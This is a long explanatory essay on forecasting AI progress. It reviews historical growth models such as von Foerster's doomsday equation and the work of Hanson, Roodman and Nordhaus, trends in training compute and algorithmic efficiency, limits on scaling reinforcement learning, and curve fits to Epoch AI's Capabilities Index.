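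Some jumps come from the choice of measure. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, so more than a decade of gradual progress appeared in the record as a single jump. The survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, though two trends are too few to conclude much about AI.

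One of the survey's trends was close to hyperbolic. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Its owners never filled its holds, and by many measures forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Whether the ship was a historic jump therefore depends on the choice of curve, and the hyperbolic curve soon stopped fitting.

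### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. They reasoned that people who communicate can help one another survive, so a larger population should grow by a larger percentage. In their equation, the percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to the population, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite in late 2026.

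The exact date, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect the equation to hold until then. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), his paper suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would keep the population within bounds.

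The equation nevertheless did well for three decades. In 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still above the equation's prediction, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. Shendruk (2026) dates the equation's failure to the 1990s in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. But population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In the late 1960s the population was growing faster than the equation predicted, which kept the total above the prediction for about 25 years after growth began to slow. By 1994 the equation predicted growth of 3% a year, a rate the world has never reached. For 2020 it predicts about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

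The failure thus showed up much earlier in the growth rate than in the total. It occurred because families had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer led to ever faster population growth. Nobody could have predicted from population totals up to 1958 when that would happen.

### Two models of world output

Growth in world output slowed less than population growth, because people became richer as well as more numerous. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models two million years of world output as a series of steady growth rates, each more than a hundred times as fast as the last. In its preferred version, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and eventually every 6.3 years under industry. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbolic curve. The comparison is unfair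 because the model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbolic curve has two or three.

Hanson also tested the approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth in the twentieth century. A simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. When fitted to all the data, the preferred version instead overestimated growth. It implies that output should have been doubling about every 13 years by 2020, but on Roodman's figures the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

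Hanson calculated that if the next growth mode resembles the earlier ones, it could arrive within a century, and output could then double about every two weeks. That estimate rests on three past changes of pace, the first being the step from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. One version of the calculation put the next mode in 1976 or 1996, dates that had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The model is better evidence that growth can change pace abruptly than of when it will do so again.

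Roodman returned to the hyperbolic curve but added chance, so that a plague or an early invention could change the path of history. The model uses estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% (a factor of 2^0.55), so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. In the model, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

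The probability of this impossible outcome is so high because it assumes that growth will keep following this kind of equation, and allows only for bad luck and imprecise estimates. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data before each date and predicting the next value. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, and all four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The industrial revolution was thus a larger break than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

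The date at which the fitted curves reach infinity is also unstable. The best hyperbolic fit in Hanson's paper, to data ending around 2000, reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's data end only two decades later, but his fit reaches infinity in 2047, 43 years after Hanson's. The two used different data and methods, but the predicted date moved back by more years than the data advanced, which makes it a poor guide to timing. Roodman treats infinity as a sign that some neglected factor will take over, such as the time innovations need to spread or the depletion of natural resources. He thinks growth could still become enormous before that, most plausibly through AI. A reader who commented on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* was more skeptical, arguing that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point.

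### Does AI belong with these records?

Productivity in the richest countries has grown more slowly than exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital rises by a roughly constant amount each year. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that professional forecasts also match this pattern better than an exponential one. By this measure, the great breakthroughs caused lasting increases in the yearly gain but no continuing acceleration.

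In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to explain how world output could accelerate for 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies grew at a constant rate for the last 150. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that the lack of acceleration in growth since 1880 is unsurprising if ideas become harder to find.

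This explanation is the main reason the old records are relevant to AI, which might restore the feedback loop by doing the work of people. The records cannot confirm that it will, because people still did the research after the arrival of farming, steam power and electricity. They show only that growth can accelerate for a very long time when its main inputs all increase with output.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

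Nordhaus looked for signs that computers in the United States had already created a feedback loop that accelerates growth. In his model, the economy combines information capital, such as computers and software, with labour and other inputs. Growth accelerates without limit if information capital can replace those inputs easily enough that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. In one simulation, with σ at 1.25 and capital becoming 10% more productive each year, growth exploded after about 70 years. Nordhaus derived five signs of this acceleration and added a sixth test for gains that official statistics might miss.

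| Sign | Evidence up to about 2015 | Date of singularity if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear, with σ near 1 | None |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it peaked in the 1950s | None |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | None |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | More than a century away |
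| Unmeasured gains appear in other industries | No | None |

Here a singularity means economic growth above 20% a year. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and the 2021 version of his paper still placed it no earlier than 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*. Hanson went further in *Failed Singularity Model*, counting four of the six predictions as rejected.

The tests are good evidence that the US economy was not accelerating by 2015. The projected dates are much weaker evidence, because Nordhaus calculated the date for capital's share by extending a straight line until the share reached 80% of income. If the share rises faster as computers improve, it will reach 80% sooner. The data also end before AI agents took on research work. An acceleration in AI research would start inside a few companies that employ a tiny share of the country's workers, and it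 could continue for years before it showed up in national productivity.

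## Growth in computing power and in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can track AI's main inputs almost quarterly. Computing power has grown exponentially since 2020, and by late 2026 its growth rate was either steady or falling. Algorithmic efficiency may have been improving faster since 2024, but estimates differ too widely to be sure.

### Compute for training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in all.

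Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the whole measured rise.

Part of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year, and on that trend it will reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods would finish ahead. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

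The fivefold annual growth rate is well supported up to early 2025 but partly an extrapolation after that, because recent data are poor. In mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If growth had stayed fivefold, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. Such a run may exist, since developers now disclose little about their training, but they have also sometimes chosen smaller runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text.

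Growth can be checked against each company's total computing capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. By these estimates, capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. The 90% interval for the last chip figure runs from 1.25 to 2.2 million, so steady fourfold annual growth fits the data as well as acceleration does.

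Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's rose much faster in 2026, from around $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, and much of the capacity serves customers. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up, according to Globaia, but the role of research compute is still disputed.

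### Chips and spending

The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew sixfold, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Growth in the total stock of chips lags growth in sales. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and the stock had tripled within the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock must eventually slow to the same rate. At that point, 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold will have come from the latest year's sales. The slowdown may already have begun, since Epoch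 AI puts the growth of computing capacity over the year to autumn 2026 at 2.6-fold.

Spending grows more slowly than computing power because chips keep improving. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that it would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. If spending grows 1.7-fold each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, the computing power that companies buy should grow 2.5-fold. This roughly matches the sales data, though some of the money pays for buildings, leases and maintenance. Two steady exponentials are therefore enough to explain the growth in chip sales, with no sign of a feedback loop.

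| Series | Latest growth per year | Shape | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5-fold | Steady, but uncertain after early 2025 | Money and length of runs |
| OpenAI's total capacity | About 4-fold (2023–2025) | Steady | Its share of world supply |
| New chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | Slower than in 2023, roughly steady since | Chip and memory supply |
| World stock of chips | 2.6- to 3-fold | Slowing towards 2.5-fold | Chip sales |
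| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | Steady since August 2024 | Power and construction time |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7-fold | Steady | Cash flow and borrowing |

### How long can compute keep growing?

Chip supply is currently the tightest limit. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Memory has become a large part of the problem and now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component cost. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of chip factory capacity. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before manufacturers need many more factories. Supply can still jump when one company expands. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and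 third quarters of 2026.

Power and construction take longer to expand. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion and takes around two years to build, and AI chips worldwide already draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has nevertheless doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If no other site reaches that capacity sooner, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

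Investors have so far been willing to pay. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, forcing them to borrow more or draw on savings. Even a young company like Anthropic can get such loans. When it announced a $50 billion data-centre programme in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without such protection, at 8.5% interest. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing power.

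The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. The five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

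After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep supply growing fourfold a year, with chips improving by 49%, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of today's world output. That would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy. Otherwise, compute growth should slow around the end of the decade. Redwood Research also expected compute growth to slow by about 2029, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later. Capability could keep rising even then, since companies would still be adding better chips and training new models.

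### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much the compute needed to reach a given score falls each year. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year.

One way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency for language models is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. With few models to compare, the line can be far too steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for 12 months, the gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

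The other method is a statistical model that separates the effect of compute from everything else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind, gives each AI model a single capability score. The score rises by k when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Better software raises it by a further b each year. The yearly efficiency gain is the growth in compute that would have had the same effect as the software:

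yearly efficiency gain = e^(b/k)

Comparing models of different sizes within a family shows how much compute alone helps. For Meta's LLaMA family, k is 0.18 and b is 0.30, so the gain is about fivefold a year. For LLaMA 2, k is 0.20 and b is 0.26, so the gain is about fourfold. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimated gain a lot. If k for LLaMA were 0.12 instead of 0.18, the gain would be 12-fold.

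Another weakness of both methods is that they use whatever models companies happened to release, and the companies with the most compute may also have the best software. Parker Whitfill, an economist who helped estimate σ, argued that this could make efficiency growth look much faster or slower than it is.

### From threefold to tenfold a year

For a long time, the standard figure was Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency had improved threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates are higher. *Rosetta Stone* estimated sixfold a year, as Epoch AI reported in late 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold that year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and estimated tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

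The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing score falls as new models appear. Distillation can make this kind of catching up much easier than advancing the best models.

Two sets of experiments suggest much slower progress at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from small Transformers and measured how much more compute they then needed. All the improvements since the older LSTM design together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

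The team attributes much of the gap to scale. It extrapolated the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM to 352-fold at 2023 levels of compute. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of the total comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

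The team extrapolated these figures over several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Its main point, that the measured rate depends on the model chosen for comparison, does not require exact numbers. Transformers trained on growing amounts of compute appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but the same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, which gives a growth rate of zero.

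Because so much of the gain in efficiency depends on scale, slower growth in compute could also slow progress in efficiency. In the team's calculation, compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a 63% annual gain in efficiency means that efficiency rises with roughly the cube root of compute. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do now, efficiency would rise 37% a year under the same relationship.

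Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied.

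Patel and Han warn that many innovations mainly made very large training runs possible, a benefit their small models could not show. Large models may also gain less from carefully filtered text, because they have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. Most of the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers cannot keep filtering a fixed archive forever. However, AI agents could test many ways of selecting data, which might speed up this kind of progress.

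| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, best guess | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 60-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data at small scale | 1.57-fold |

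The threefold and tenfold estimates cover different stages of training and use different methods, so the rise from one to the other does not show that efficiency growth has accelerated. A one-time jump in efficiency could also produce the rise. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute would have, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. If efficiency otherwise grew threefold a year, it would grow 90-fold over a two-year period that included this jump, an average of 9.5-fold a year. Over three years, the average would be 6.5-fold.

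### What it takes to double the pace

If compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold. To double that pace, developers have to fit two years of growth into one, which means growth of 12 × 12 = 144-fold. If compute still grows only 4-fold, efficiency must supply the rest:

144 / 4 = 36-fold a year

The compute needed for a given score then halves every 2.3 months instead of every 7.6 months, so algorithmic progress has to be 3.3 times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for other starting rates.

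| Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Efficiency needed to double the pace | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 36-fold | 3.3 times |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 45-fold | 3.5 times |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold | 500-fold | 2.7 times |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 22.5-fold | 2.8 times |

If compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold, efficiency growth would have to rise from 3-fold to 6-fold to keep effective compute on its old path. In that case, AI researchers could raise the exponential rate of algorithmic progress by 60% without changing the overall pace.

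### Was the boost from reinforcement learning temporary?

One explanation for the faster progress since 2024 is that developers found a new use for compute, reinforcement learning, which was cheap at first. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, already cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

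Developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning far faster than total training compute. OpenAI used ten times as much of it to train o3 as to train o1, released four months earlier. At that pace it would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute was growing four- or fivefold. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs by about 2026. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

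The philosopher Toby Ord showed in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) why the cheap phase had to end. The table follows his reasoning and sets the cost of pretraining at 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. The first two increases add little to the total budget, but the later ones multiply it. A chart xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind.

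Ord also argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's published charts, a model needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to go from 20% to 80% on a mathematics competition. Letting the model reason for about 100 times as long had the same effect. He roughly estimated that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute that much while at most doubling their training costs, but a second such increase would multiply those costs by a million. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

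The prediction that followed was that growth in capability would slow in 2026, and some forecasters expected it to return to its old rate in 2027.

The prediction of a slowdown in 2026 had proved wrong by that autumn, at least on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch's November update reports that the leading score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, about a month after Grok 4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year over the period when growth should have slowed.

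The reasoning could still be right if other gains replaced the easy ones. Some could come from pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its leading models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for 18 months and then fixed the problems that had held up its pretraining. Gains could also come from the help of AI agents, which METR credits with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. The leading companies' compute also kept growing three- to fourfold a year, so reinforcement learning could keep expanding at that rate even after it had caught up.

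Ord expected most further gains to come from letting models reason for longer, which makes every use more expensive. Falling prices have made that expense less of an obstacle. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing about 3-fold. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But these are gains at a fixed level of capability, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that new, harder tasks often need more steps and so cost more at first.

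It is too early to test the prediction for 2027. The leading score will be about 180 in September 2027 if the index keeps its present pace, or about 173 if the pace halves.

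## Curve fits to capability indices

A forecast of 180 or 173 points for September 2027 extends a line through past scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It depends on choosing the right curve and on a point meaning the same in 2027 as in 2023. Since 2023, a shallow straight line followed by a steeper one has fitted the leading scores better than a single line. Curves that accelerate continuously fitted nearly as well up to early 2026, but scores since then favour the straight line.

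### How the index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress only briefly, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%. Epoch AI found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha). The model's expected score is

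score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-curve, similar to the formulas of item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who took different tests. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark is most sensitive at that level, and one with a steep slope distinguishes models only within a narrow range around that level.

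Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2 per point, and three models.

| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 130 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| C | Not tested | 50% | 150 |

Model B's scores on both benchmarks make it possible to compare their difficulty. By the formula, a score of 88% puts B 10 points above the easy benchmark, and 12% puts it 10 points below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult, and model C is 20 points more capable than model A, although the two never took the same test. GPT-5 mini links two real benchmarks in a similar way. At its medium setting, it had an ECI of 142 and scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

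Epoch AI has to estimate every slope, difficulty and capability at once, by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

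Rating each model with a single number is a simplification, but it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained about 81% of the variation in scores. It was less accurate where companies had specialized. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on one that uses images. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because few models have done well on them yet.

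### The trend break of 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took the models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend and chose the one where two connected straight lines best fit the scores.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
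| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The line with a bend scored better on both, with odds of about 13 to 1 on one and 6 to 1 on the other. It also scored better in about 90% and 80%, respectively, of 2,000 random resamplings of the data. This is good evidence that the pace changed, but 17 data points are too few to determine precisely when or by how much.

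*Rosetta Stone* found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times with the same kind of method. In its tests on simulated data, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a doubling in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. An apparent acceleration in the index is therefore a reason to look for other evidence. METR's time horizon, which also began to rise faster in 2024, provides some.

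Forecasters could not have predicted the change from the scores alone. According to *Rosetta Stone*, a straight line drawn in September 2024 through the leading scores would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

### Eight curves on four measures

The trend-break analysis compared a one-line fit with a two-line fit. It did not test a smooth, continuously accelerating curve, which a compounding feedback loop would produce. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves. In the formulas, y is the score and t is time.

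| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a bend | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
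| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It built the mathematics and WeirdML indices from results on individual questions, using much the same formula as the ECI.

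A curve with more parameters can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed the later scores. Then it added the next model and repeated both steps, continuing through the data. Epoch AI decided beforehand that the main test would be the average error over the next six months, which is long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to repeat several times with a few years of data.

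The analysis also used four versions of the data, because the choice of models can affect the result. For example, if developers release small upgrades more often, a list of record-setting models grows faster even when the pace of progress is the same. One version therefore used straight lines between successive records to give a value for every day. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

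The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

On WeirdML, a single line predicted best and there was no sign of acceleration. This may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to detect a change.

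The three positive results are not fully independent, since FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME count towards both the mathematics index and the ECI. Epoch AI also sorted the models into two groups knowing that reasoning models had proved important. The test shows that this split describes the change well, but nobody could have used it to forecast the change in early 2024. Finally, Epoch AI allowed the five smooth curves to speed up but not to slow down, so it compared only steady and accelerating progress and did not test an S-curve.

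### Why several curves fitted almost equally well

Epoch AI checked how stable each ranking was by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time. A rival curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best. On each measure, several accelerating curves were among the best, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

A simplified version of the ECI data shows why. Suppose the index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for another two. The best-fitting quadratic curve speeds up smoothly over those four years, from 5 points a year at the start to 18 at the end, but it typically differs from the two lines by half a point and never by more than 1.3. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in real scores. For GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, the 90% interval in Epoch AI's later data runs from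 159 to 165.

The difference becomes obvious only in the forecasts. The table gives the points gained since the end of the straight-line data.

| Time after the last data | Steady pace of 15 points a year | Quadratic curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 15 | 20.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 years | 30 | 43.6 | 13.6 |

Epoch AI's main test uses forecasts six months ahead. At that horizon, the forecasts from a line with a bend and from a smooth acceleration differ by less than 3 points, about the margin of error of a single score. The test could therefore reject a single line over the whole period but could hardly distinguish a bend from a smooth acceleration. After two years, the two forecasts differ by almost as much as a year of progress.

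### Scores since the study

Later data help with that choice. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

Within the reasoning era, the pace shows no sign of rising further. The leading score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The quadratic curve in the example would have been rising by about 18 points a year at the end of 2025 and faster in 2026.

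Short stretches of the series can be misleading. No model released in the rest of that summer beat Claude Fable 5, and by the end of August the best score was 2.5 points below the trend line, which might have looked like the start of a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra's score in September put the series back on the line. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says the index moved to a Bayesian model in November, with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Scores from before and after the change may therefore not match exactly.

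The newer fits also help explain why the trend-break analysis put the break before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. That analysis dated the break to April, with a 90% interval ending in August. Its two lines had to meet, so it could not represent a jump. In the newer fits, reasoning models started 4.7 points ahead of other models, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the shallower one in February 2024, so a jump in September can look like a bend several months earlier.

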